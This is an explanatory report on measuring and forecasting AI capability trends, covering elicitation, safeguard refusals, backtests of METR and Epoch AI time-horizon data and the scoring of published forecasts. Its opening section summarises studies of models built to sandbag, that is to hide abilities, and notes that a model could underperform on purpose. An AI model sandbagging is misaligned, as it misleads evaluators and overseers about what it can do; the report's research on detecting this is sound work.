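A model may fail a test because its training never covered the test's format or tools. A little additional training, called fine-tuning, can fix this. But fine-tuning can also teach the model something new, so if the model then passes, testers have to work out whether it already had the ability.

Researchers test ways of recovering hidden abilities on models deliberately built to hide one, because they know what those models could do before. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared several methods on small Mistral models. In one type of model, a common form of fine-tuning raised average accuracy to 39%, with a spread of 12 points over five trials, while putting five worked examples in the prompt raised it to 58%. In another type, the worked examples raised accuracy to only 27%, while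 fine-tuning all the weights raised it to 58%. A tester who used only one of these methods would have missed much of the ability in one of the two types.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested eleven models with deliberately hidden abilities, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion weights. A method that changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it, recovered as much of the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions as fine-tuning did. The paper treats results from prompting alone as a lower bound on a model's ability. Neither study shows how much an ordinary frontier model would gain, because its developers have not hidden an ability in it.

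A model could also underperform on purpose, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much ability this hides in practice. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used ten purpose-built models and one team of testers, too few to establish a general detection rate. It also warns that hidden abilities may be easier to recover from purpose-built models than from a model that underperforms for its own reasons.

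The gap between what a model does in tests and what it could do with more training has probably shrunk for programming and mathematics, where developers now train models extensively before release. It may stay large in fields they neglect. Outsiders can measure this gap on models with downloadable weights by further training them, but for closed models they usually depend on the developer.

### Refusals caused by safeguards

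Safeguards lower a score when a model, or a filter around it, blocks a test task and the scorer records a failure. Even a modest refusal rate can greatly shorten the measured time horizon. Suppose safeguards block a quarter of hacking tasks of every length. The measured success rate is then 50% at the task length where the model would succeed two thirds of the time without safeguards. With the slope calculated earlier for Claude Opus 4.5, the measured horizon is only 30% of the true one, so the safeguards mask 1.7 doublings. If they blocked more than half of the tasks at every length, the measured success rate would never reach 50%, and there would be no 50% horizon to measure.

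Tests are likely to increasingly understate what models can do in hacking and biology, because developers tighten access as models become more dangerous, as they did with GPT-6 Astra and the Claude Mythos models. The same model can then appear to stall in one field while advancing in another.

Refusals are easier to identify than most other things that hide what a model can do, because they appear in the record of the attempt. Testers should report them separately and, where the developer allows it, repeat the test without the safeguards. Leaving out the blocked tasks is a poor substitute, because if the safeguards mainly block the hardest attacks, the remaining tasks are too easy and the estimated time horizon is too long.

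### A fixed protocol and a best-effort protocol

Measuring a trend requires test conditions that stay the same across models, but estimating the current level of capability requires conditions that improve with each model. No single set-up can do both, so a forecaster can keep two protocols and use the difference between their results to correct the predicted date for reaching a threshold.

The fixed protocol sets the tasks, harness, tools, number of attempts, budget and treatment of cheating for every model. The budget is the hardest choice. METR (2026), in a July note on measures of ability, explains that a score at fixed spending is enough if performance levels off early, but is less useful if performance keeps rising with spending. A low cap can keep an old test usable, though it can also distort the trend. According to an AISI post quoted in the note, success rates without the 2.5-million-token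 cap were too high to calculate time horizons.

Testers can reduce that conflict by running each attempt to a high limit and recording the point at which it succeeds. They can then calculate the score for every lower limit from the same runs. This works only if the model behaves the same whatever limit it expects, and METR notes that an agent may plan differently for a day's work than for a week's.

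Under the best-effort protocol, testers try several harnesses, including the model maker's own, and raise the token budget until extra tokens stop improving the score. McFadyen and colleagues regard growth in the score as weak when using ten times as many tokens would add less than one percentage point. If the score never levels off, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Testers should also remove safeguards and try further training where they have access. They should choose the best set-up on practice tasks and score it on new ones, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. AISI published a structured protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025.

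The forecaster then needs both results for the newest model and at least one older one. If the gap between the results, measured in doublings, is the same for both models, only the level of the trend needs correcting. If the gap is larger for the newer model, the best-effort results give the better slope. Testers have to plan this before old models become unavailable. The early part of a series can easily lose its comparison, as happened when METR changed its test suite in January and left out the models from before 2023.

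Multiplying the gap in doublings by the doubling time converts it into months. AISI's horizons of two hours with the small budget and 14 hours with the large one are 2.8 doublings apart. The small-budget series doubles every 4.7 months, so it would take about 13 months to reach 14 hours. The large-budget series doubles every 2.9 months, so it would have passed two hours about eight months before it reached 14. The estimates differ because the gap is growing, so the forecaster should extend the best-effort line itself instead of subtracting either number from the original date.

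Testers could check whether the large-budget trend gains 60% more doublings a year than the small-budget trend by running the best model from a year earlier at both budgets. If it does, the larger budget should have lengthened the frontier horizon at that time by a factor of only about 2.4, compared with seven now.

Benchmarks scored in percentages need a different conversion, based on dates. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games with its maker's memory settings. METR had published results for that model in June, and by September Astra had passed 38.3% on the Standard harness. The Standard series therefore lagged by roughly three months, though this estimate is imprecise because the two scores come from different sets of games. Progress was so fast that even a 25-point gap shifted the date only slightly.

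A gap also has to be larger than the noise. METR reports that the error bars on its time horizons have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. Two results for one model on the same tasks share some of that error, so the forecaster should resample the tasks and calculate the gap each time. If one harness scores higher in only about half of the resamples, as Claude Code did against ReAct, the forecast date needs no correction for the choice of harness.

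## Testing a method on past data

After choosing a curve, a window and a correction for masking, a forecaster can use a backtest to check how those choices would have worked in the past. They apply the method only to data up to a past date and compare its predictions with what came next. A backtest gives results immediately, whereas a forecast published in advance may take years to check, but the person running the backtest already knows what happened.

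The forecaster picks a cut-off date and sets aside every later score. They fit the curve to the remaining scores, extend it to the dates of the later models, and compare the predictions with the measurements. For time horizons, a convenient measure of error is log₂(predicted ÷ measured), which counts doublings, so −1 means that the predicted horizon was half the measured one. Forecasters usually combine errors by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root, which gives large misses extra weight. They then move the cut-off forward, often by one model, and repeat the test. The test uses an expanding window if the fitting data keep the same start date and grow at each step.

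A good fit to data the method has already seen is much weaker evidence than an accurate prediction of data it hasn't seen, because a flexible enough curve can fit almost anything. In METR's January 2026 table, GPT-4 (March 2023) has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) 60 minutes and o3 (April 2025) 121 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, a quadratic curve passes exactly through all three points. Extended to 24 November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 was released, the curve predicts a horizon of 93 hours, but the measured horizon of Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes. A straight line through GPT-4 and o3 fits the earlier data worse, putting Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 95 minutes instead of 60, but its prediction for Opus 4.5 is much closer, at 5 hours 39 minutes.

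Searching through many methods creates the same problem. *The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026), a self-published book that applies the testing standards of quantitative finance to AI forecasts, describes trading strategies that did very well on the data used to design them and failed under proper testing. If someone tries two hundred strategies, the best will have an impressive past record even if none works.

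### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI published the most thorough public backtest of capability trends on 16 April 2026, to test whether progress had accelerated. The study used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each. In the table, *y* is the score, *t* is time, and the other letters are numbers estimated from the data.

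| Curve | Formula | Growth it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | A separate straight line for reasoning models and for all others | A jump and a new constant rate |
| Line with at most one bend | Straight before and after the bend | One change of rate |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rate rises steadily |
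| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Acceleration that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Rate itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Score becomes infinite at *t*₀ |

On the METR measure, which is already a logarithm, the exponential curve means that the doubling time itself halves at regular intervals.

Epoch AI used an expanding window, fitting each curve to the scores up to a cut-off date, predicting all later scores, then adding one observation to the fitting data and repeating the process. The first cut-off was January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML, which gave each curve at least four or five points to start from. Epoch AI measured errors for the next point and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months of the cut-off. It had chosen six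 months as the main test beforehand, as a compromise between forecasting usefully far ahead and having enough data left to check the forecasts.

Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so the analysts prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only models that set a record when they came out, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily series, one by holding the best score flat until the next record and the other by drawing a line between records. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

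Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions for the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML. Epoch AI also checked whether each result depended on a few observations by dropping one point, or a tenth of a daily series, and ranking the curves again. It counted any curve that beat the original top performer in at least 5% of these trials among the best performers. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

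Several faster-than-linear curves did nearly as well as the split, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The curves give similar forecasts six months ahead, so the choice between them matters mainly for thresholds several years away.

### Hindsight in the reasoning split

Epoch AI's analysts knew in April 2026 that reasoning models had changed the field, and they used that knowledge when they designed one of the curves. OpenAI released the first such models, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024, so at a cut-off in January or June 2024 the second line, for reasoning models, had no points and nobody would have thought to draw it.

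Ho and colleagues tested an ordinary forecast by extending a straight line through their data from before September 2024. It slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when every model that set a record was a reasoning model. They chose the cutoff because it was close to the worst possible date for the method, so their test also uses hindsight, but in a way that makes the method look worse.

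The objection is weaker for later cut-offs. By the end of 2024 a forecaster could have separated reasoning models from the rest without looking at their scores, because OpenAI had presented o1 as a new kind of model. But the forecaster would have had very little data for the second line, the one for reasoning models. In a table from Epoch AI, o1-mini scores 136.6 on the ECI and o1, released 96 days later, scores 142.7. A line through these two points rises by 23 points a year and predicts 150.2 for o3 in April 2025, but o3 scored 147.1. The same page gives a rate since September 2024 of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. Even with the right categories, the forecaster would have started with a slope more than one and a half times the later estimate for reasoning models.

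The ECI data published since the study offer some support for splitting the trend into two straight lines. In September 2026, Epoch AI still described the frontier's advance since the first reasoning models as linear, which fits two lines better than a curve that keeps bending upwards. However, the study had already used much of the data behind that description.

The category is also less clear-cut than its name suggests. Epoch AI notes that models began writing out their reasoning, developers used more reinforcement learning, and models used more computing power to answer, all within a few months. The breaks in the scores do not line up neatly with the category either. The April 2024 break in the ECI predates every public reasoning model, while Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024.

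Ho and colleagues tested their search for breaks on simulated data with a known trend. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months. But when the data contained no acceleration, it still reported one in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommend treating a reported acceleration as a reason to look for other evidence. On the real data, the estimated slope rose 1.95-fold, just short of the twofold change the method requires to report an acceleration.

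### A backtest on METR's figures

METR's January table is small enough for a backtest by hand. With a cut-off just after o3's release on 16 April 2025, the forecaster can draw a line from GPT-4 to o3. The horizon rises from 3.5 to 121 minutes in 764 days, which is 5.1 doublings, or one about every 150 days. Opus 4.5 came out 222 days after o3, enough time for 1.49 more doublings, so its predicted horizon is 121 × 2^1.49, or about 339 minutes.

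A rival method extrapolates the long-run trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the original time-horizon paper, estimates a doubling time of 207 days (interval 166 to 240) for models from 2019 up to o3. Starting from o3's score, this trend predicts a time horizon of about 254 minutes for Opus 4.5. METR measured 320 minutes (interval 170 to 729), so both methods pass because their predictions fall within the interval. The faster trend's prediction was 0.08 doublings too high, and the long-run trend's was 0.33 doublings too low.

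This test was easy to pass. Starting from o3, any doubling time between 86 and 453 days gives a prediction inside the interval, and that range includes all the rates METR reported for its different windows. The interval probably makes the test too lenient. Kwa and colleagues explain that errors are highly correlated between models, because a suite whose tasks happen to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon. So they are more confident about the trend's slope than about any one model's horizon. A stricter test would resample the tasks, recalculate the horizons of o3 and Opus 4.5 each time, and check the growth between them.

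Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, was a harder test. The faster line predicts a horizon of 475 minutes and the slower one 325. METR (2026) put the horizon at 719 minutes (11 hours 59 minutes), and Lee gives the interval as 5 to 66 hours. Both predictions fall within that interval, but the slower line's is close to the lower end. The faster line reaches 719 minutes in early May 2026, three months after the model's release, and the slower one at the end of September.

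METR corrected its method on 3 March 2026. The scores used here for o3 and Opus 4.5 predate the correction, while the 719 minutes for Opus 4.6 includes it. METR first reported 870 minutes for Opus 4.6. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by 20%, the largest cut METR reported, and left o3's score unchanged, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 256 minutes. The slower trend's forecast of 254 minutes would then be almost exact, and the faster trend's forecast would be a third too high.

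The result for Opus 4.6 depends just as much on the choice of analysis. METR's noise correction gives 458 minutes, close to the faster line's forecast of 475. The same correction applied only to private tasks gives 320, close to the slower line's forecast of 325. The two methods' forecasts differ by less than METR's reasonable analyses of a single model do, so this backtest is not enough to choose between the methods.

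The next table moves the cut-off, each time drawing a line from GPT-4 to the latest model then available. Predictions are in minutes.

| Cut-off just after | Doubling time | Opus 4.5 (measured 320) | Opus 4.6 (measured 719) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 174 days | 178 | 238 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 150 days | 339 | 475 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 148 days | 357 | 502 |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 151 days | – | 447 |

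Ending the data two months earlier, before o3, nearly halves the prediction for Opus 4.5. A report that showed only the April cut-off would make the method look much better than it is. The predictions also depend on the starting model. METR's table also includes a November 2023 version of GPT-4, with a horizon of 3.6 minutes. A line from that version to o3 doubles every 104 days and predicts 532 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 866 for Opus 4.6. It is less accurate than the original line for Opus 4.5 but more accurate for Opus 4.6.

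### Data the forecaster did not have

The figures above were not available in April 2025. On METR's older suite, GPT-4 scored 5.4 minutes and o3 scored 94. A line through those scores doubles every 185 days and predicts 216 minutes for Opus 4.5, while the 207-day trend predicts 198. METR measured Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on that suite, so both predictions would have been a quarter to a third too low. The January revision lowered GPT-4's score and raised o3's, which reduced the error of the line through them from 0.42 doublings to 0.08.

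Using revised scores in a backtest gives the method information that was not available at the cut-off, even though those scores may be more accurate. Saving dated copies of the data solves this, because each test can use the copy that existed at its cut-off. Saks recommends freezing the information in this way and scoring forecasts against what has happened since.

For most of the ECI's record, no copy exists of the scores as they stood at the time. Epoch AI's first cut-off for the index was in June 2024, more than a year before Ho and colleagues published the method behind it. Epoch AI later extended the series back to December 2021 and advised caution with values from before 2023. A model's score can also change without a retest, because the method estimates all models and benchmarks together. If results from later models show that a benchmark was harder than it seemed, the 2024 models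 that did well on it can move up. A cleaner backtest would recalculate the whole index at each cut-off from the benchmark results published by then. *Our latest work*, from Epoch AI, lists another change on 4 November 2026, when the ECI moved to a Bayesian model to improve its uncertainty estimates. A backtest run before that date may therefore give a different result when repeated.

Scores are also published after the models are released. According to the log on METR's tracker, METR added Opus 4.5's time horizon on 19 December 2025, nearly four weeks after the model's release, and added the horizon for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, on 3 February 2026. A backtest with a cut-off of 1 December 2025 must exclude both scores, but selecting models by release date would include them. In May 2026 METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the models without a horizon, so a backtest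 on its data cannot check predictions for them.

### Few independent tests

Repeating a backtest with later cut-offs makes it look larger than it is, because the tests share data. Every line in the table above underpredicts Opus 4.6, but those four misses all depend on one noisy score. Epoch AI's test periods also overlap. Its cut-offs for time horizons begin in January 2024, 27 months before the study appeared, which leaves room for only four six-month periods that don't overlap. There are three such periods for the ECI and two for WeirdML. METR's January trend is based on only 11 models that set a record.

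The three measures overlap, so they don't provide three separate confirmations. They cover many of the same models, and Epoch AI's FrontierMath results are used in both the ECI and the mathematics index. One unusually strong release can therefore change the ranking of the curves on several measures at once.

Testing a trend on earlier models adds some evidence. Kwa and colleagues dropped their shortest tasks, fitted a trend to models from 2023 to 2025 and checked whether it also described progress since 2019. They concluded that the two trends agreed, although growth in the later period was about 20% faster. For a threshold five doublings away, that difference moves the forecast date by almost six months.

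With so few tests, choosing the best of many methods is risky. Epoch AI compared eight curves under four ways of preparing the data, and the combination with the smallest error probably benefited from some luck. Saks proposes widening a forecast's interval according to how many versions the forecaster tried. He predicted beforehand that his method would widen one well-known forecast's interval by a factor of at least 2.3, but the calculated factor was 1.285. He also acknowledges that his formulas, which come from finance, assume independent observations from an unchanging process, and that AI progress does not meet those assumptions. A simpler safeguard is to set aside the most recent data until the method is final, then test the method on that data once.

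The test should also use the same time horizon as the forecast. Accurate predictions six months ahead do not show that a method can predict three years ahead. Scores that begin in 2023 cover hardly enough time for one three-year trial.

### Test periods with the same masking

A backtest on public scores tests whether a method can predict later public scores. If developers held models back for about four months throughout both the fitting and test periods, the method could pass without any information about the best internal systems. The same is true if weak elicitation hides a constant number of doublings.

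A method that did well on past data can still forecast badly if masking changes after the last test. Suppose a straight line predicted public scores perfectly while the mask was constant, and the mask then starts growing by one doubling a year. After a year, the forecast is one doubling too high for public models, though its slope is still right for internal ones. Testing at more cut-off dates from the earlier period would not have revealed this risk.

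Changing the test software can also change the measured doubling time. In January, METR moved its tests from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the same older tasks, the move lowered o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78 and Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270, which shortened the doubling time between the two models from 137 days to 124. The main backtest above also combines results from both systems, because METR tested GPT-4 on Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew the model. The effect there is probably small, since o3's horizon on the new tasks was 116 minutes with one system and 119 with the other.

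A forecaster can test a method using cut-off dates where masking is known to change. The unreleased models in METR's assessment of Anthropic allow one such test. The forecaster would fit a line to the public Claude models up to the summer of 2026, extend it, and measure how far Models 2, 3 and 4 lie from it. A large miss would show that the method works only for public scores. A close match would be weaker evidence, because the test covers one company and uses scores that Anthropic produced itself.

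Release dates can also turn a missed forecast into a successful one. If Anthropic had kept Opus 4.6 private until early May 2026, its 719 minutes would have fallen exactly on the faster line, even though the model would have been the same. When a developer has disclosed when training ended, the forecaster can rerun the backtest with that date. If the error changes by several months, it reflects release decisions more than the curve.

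## Checking dated forecasts against what happened

A forecast published before the outcome is a stricter test than a backtest, if it is specific enough to score. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who in November 2026 saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. His forecast has a deadline but no numerical probability, so it can't be scored whatever happens.

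Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast is easier to check. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted what the longest 50% time horizon of any model on METR's software tasks would be at the end of 2026. According to her essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 and her 80th percentile about 40.

### Scoring a probability range

Her range amounts to an 80% chance that the horizon would exceed 15 hours, a 50% chance that it would exceed 24 and a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. A common way to score yes-or-no predictions like these is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

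| Horizon at the end of 2026 | Above 15 hours? (80%) | Above 24 hours? (50%) | Above 40 hours? (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 60 hours | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.31 |

A forecaster who knew nothing and answered 50% to all three questions would get a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happened. Cotra's forecasts score better than that if the final figure is 30 hours and worse if it is 60.

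The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If Cotra believes there is a 20% chance of more than 40 hours and says so, her expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If she says 5% to sound confident, her expected penalty rises to about 0.18, and if she hedges at 50%, to 0.25.

With only three cut-off points, a change from 39 hours to 41 nearly triples the penalty. Scorers can avoid such jumps by using many cut-offs, which leads to the continuous ranked probability score. But under any scoring rule, a single question provides little evidence of how good a forecaster is. A forecaster who gives 20% to each of many events should see about a fifth of them happen, and checking that takes dozens of questions.

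### Unreached thresholds and replaced tests

Many forecasts name a date that is still in the future, but a scorer can mark part of such a forecast early. If a forecaster gave a 20% chance of a month-long horizon by the end of 2026 and 50% by the end of 2027, and no model reaches it in 2026, the first prediction gets a penalty of 0.04 and the second can't be scored yet. The forecaster's implied chance that a model will reach it during 2027 is then 30 of the remaining 80 percentage points, or 37.5%.

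Leaving thresholds out of the record until a model crosses them biases the result. The record then includes every case in which progress beat the forecast, but omits those in which the forecast date passed and no model has yet crossed the threshold. This makes forecasters look too cautious even if their errors are evenly balanced.

Replacing a test can change whether a forecast counts as correct, even if the models don't change. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 138 minutes on METR's first task suite and 214 minutes on the next. A forecast that a model would reach three hours by the end of that month was wrong on the suite in use at the time but right on its replacement. The resolution rule should therefore name the suite and include a fallback in case it is replaced. The fallback could be to convert between suites using models tested on both, or to let a named judge decide.

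Cancelling a question when its test suite is replaced is a poor fallback. METR has replaced its suites because models became too capable for them to measure well, so the cancelled questions would disproportionately be those on which progress was fast.

### Six forecasts and the figures so far

The next table compares six forecasts with the figures available in November 2026. One is the median of a 2026 panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI. The 40 hours in the first three rows is an approximation of the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's new suite.

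| Forecast | Prediction | Position in November 2026 | Error so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues' seven-month trend, March 2025 | About 5 hours in September 2026 | About 40 hours | 3 doublings too low |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours | 0.7 doublings too low |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours | At least 1.3 doublings short, with weeks left |
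| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | 3.4 hours at 80% success at the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May | Almost reached seven months early |
| Ryan Greenblatt | AI makes research 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026 | About 1.8 times at Anthropic | Too low for Anthropic |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | The scenario's own pace | About 65% of that pace, later about 75% | Too fast |

Cotra made her two forecasts seven weeks apart. For the first, she extended the long-run trend and added a few hours in case the faster recent pace was real. Then Claude Opus 4.6 came out. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra no longer found it plausible that, after ten more months of progress, AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks.

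On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 24 and 100 hours is 49. If the final figure is below that, her January median was closer, and if it is above, her revision was. GPT-6 Astra dates from early September. If the frontier stood at 40 hours then, it would reach about 85 by the end of December at METR's reported November pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. Which forecast was closer may therefore depend on whether METR measures a model from the last months of the year, and whether the rule counts a measurement published in January.

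Cotra's January range was also narrow for such a noisy measure. It ran from 15 hours to 40, or 1.4 doublings. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours to 66, or 3.6 doublings. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, a 60% interval for that one model would span about 1.6 doublings, more than Cotra's whole allowance for measurement noise and ten months of unknown progress. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in the suite it introduced that January, and estimated the times for the rest.

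The Forecasting Research Institute panel's median forecast for the 80% horizon was only 0.13 doublings above the May measurement. That month METR added one model to its chart, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. If the 80% horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from there, it would be near 17 hours by the end of the year, and even at the old seven-month pace it would be about eight hours. Mythos Preview may have been an unusually high point, but progress would have had to almost stop for the panel's median to be right.

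Not all errors were in the same direction. Todd forecast six hours for Mythos Preview, assuming that the jump on Anthropic's index was real. The forecast was about twice the result, though Naam puts the model at four hours in *The Real World vs the Graphs*.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. A grade of 65% means that events took about one and a half times as long as forecast. An event forecast for April 2027, two years after publication, would happen in May 2028 at 65% of the forecast pace and in December 2027 at 75%.

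Readers started making such comparisons within months. One commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that matching the scenario required a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench by the end of August 2025. The best model scored about 64% when the scenario came out and 75% in August, a gain of 11 of the required 21 points, or 52% of the required pace.

Another commenter in the thread read the scenario's faster-than-exponential line as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes, and the commenter doubted that any model would manage an eightfold jump that year. The doubt was justified, because Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes in November, about three doublings below the line. But by Naam's figure, Mythos Preview reached four hours the following April, so the forecast was only about four months early. When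 growth is fast, a forecast can miss the level by a lot and the date by only a little. Anyone grading a threshold forecast should use the date, since a threshold forecast is meant to predict when the threshold will be reached.

AI 2027 also looks better on acceleration than on benchmark scores, so a single percentage cannot describe how it did on both. Benchmark scores had been running behind the scenario, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts METR's finding of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic several months ahead of it.

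Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, has changed his dates at least three times since publication. His median forecast for an automated coder had moved to late 2029, and in April 2026 he brought it forward to mid-2028. In November, Mother Jones quoted him as writing that the "intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all." If AI crosses the threshold in 2027, he could cite his first forecast as correct, even though a critic could cite his third as wrong. Scorers can settle this by scoring the forecast held on each day and averaging the scores over the whole period. A forecaster then gets credit for an early correct forecast only for the days they held it.

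### Greenblatt's expectation and two companies

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to the same commentary. His forecast was probably too low, since METR's central figures for Anthropic imply a factor of 1.8. The evidence does not rule it out, though, because the bottom of METR's range, 1.24, falls within Greenblatt's.

OpenAI's data fit his forecast better. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the ECI, 1.17 times Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. This is a loose check because the two figures cover different periods and groups of models, and the increase is partly due to causes other than AI. It still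 shows that the forecast needed to name a company. Mother Jones considers OpenAI's data richer than the published evidence on Anthropic, and OpenAI's conclusion much more modest.

### Whether the errors lean one way

Most forecasts built on METR's trend have been too low. Forecasters who extended the long-run doubling time missed the faster growth of 2024 to 2026. The AI Futures Project expected growth to speed up, but in August 2026 it gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR estimated three months later. AI 2027 and Todd forecast too high, so the forecasts that were too low came mainly from people who assumed a steady or slightly faster trend.

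Tallying forecasts before their target dates makes underestimation look more common than it is. The panel's median for the end of 2026 already looked too low in May, but nobody can show that a forecast for that date was too high until the date arrives. A tally in November would therefore miss Cotra's revised forecast of over 100 hours if it turns out to be an overestimate.

The forecasts are also far from independent. Cotra extended METR's chart, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's 80% horizon, and the AI Futures model starts from METR's trend. Even estimates that seem to come from elsewhere may depend on METR's work. Todd used Anthropic's capability index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, but converting index points into hours requires models that METR has measured.

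A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* forecasts have errors with a correlation of *ρ* between each pair, together they are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasts. Five forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. If METR's newest tasks happen to be easy for AI, every forecast on the list will seem too low for the same reason. Five underestimates are then closer to one observation than to five, and they give little support for a general rule that AI forecasts need shifting earlier.

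Social ties may strengthen the correlation. Mother Jones describes the people who warn of extreme risk from AI as a small community, and many of them changed their forecast dates after reading the same heavily redacted METR assessment.

### Success on real research work

A second kind of check is whether these forecasts, even when right about METR's tasks, also hold for real work. Naam argues that they badly overstate what AI systems can do there. He uses records that OpenAI published in September and extended in November, showing how often its agents succeeded on research tasks of different lengths, and a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with Gemini 4 Argon.

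| Company | Horizon on its own research tasks at 80% success | Horizon predicted from ECI scores |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 16 minutes | 33 times as long (about 9 hours) |
| Google | About 9 minutes | 41 times as long (about 6 hours) |

Naam estimates that the original AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times too high. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's chart would predict. Google's chart covers only one period, so it provides no growth rate.

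If models improve on real work as fast as they do on METR's tasks, they would close a 33-fold gap in about 18 months (five doublings at 3.6 months each). If they improve more slowly, the gap widens. Naam's case therefore depends mainly on the growth rate, which has weaker evidence than the size of the gap. A curve like METR's, fitted to OpenAI's success rates, shows the 50% horizon growing at roughly METR's pace between March and October and the 80% horizon hardly moving.

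An 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that no one could complete. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for this, because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes break. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If its success rate falls with task length as steeply as Claude Opus 4.5's does, that makes the 80% horizon about 11 times shorter, while the 50% horizon loses less than half its length. A rise in the impossible share from 10% to 15% would cut the 80% horizon by a factor of 3.3, more than offsetting four months of growth at METR's pace. Naam finds that uncertainty about the adjustment does not change his overall conclusions much, but his growth rate is reliable only if the share of impossible tasks stayed about the same.

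The mix of tasks also affects the measured success rate. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives OpenAI's success rates by type of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 72% for answering technical questions, 29% for building training and test environments, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If staff split their requests equally between monitoring and writing this code, agents would succeed 52% of the time. If staff grew more confident and delegated three of these coding tasks for every monitoring task, the rate would fall to 38.5% with no change in the model. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. People tend to hand over harder work as their tools get better, so this would probably make growth look slower than it was.

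Part of the gap in level comes from whose working time is used to measure a task. METR advises thinking of a two-hour task in its suite as what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, not someone who already knows the project. OpenAI's researchers know their own projects well. Naam accepts that the AI 2027 team had stated its horizons in METR's terms and had acknowledged that real work might look quite different. A forecast of METR horizons has to be scored against METR horizons, so OpenAI's records cannot be used to score Cotra's forecast of 24 hours. They are still a good reason not to read a 24-hour horizon as a day of a researcher's work.

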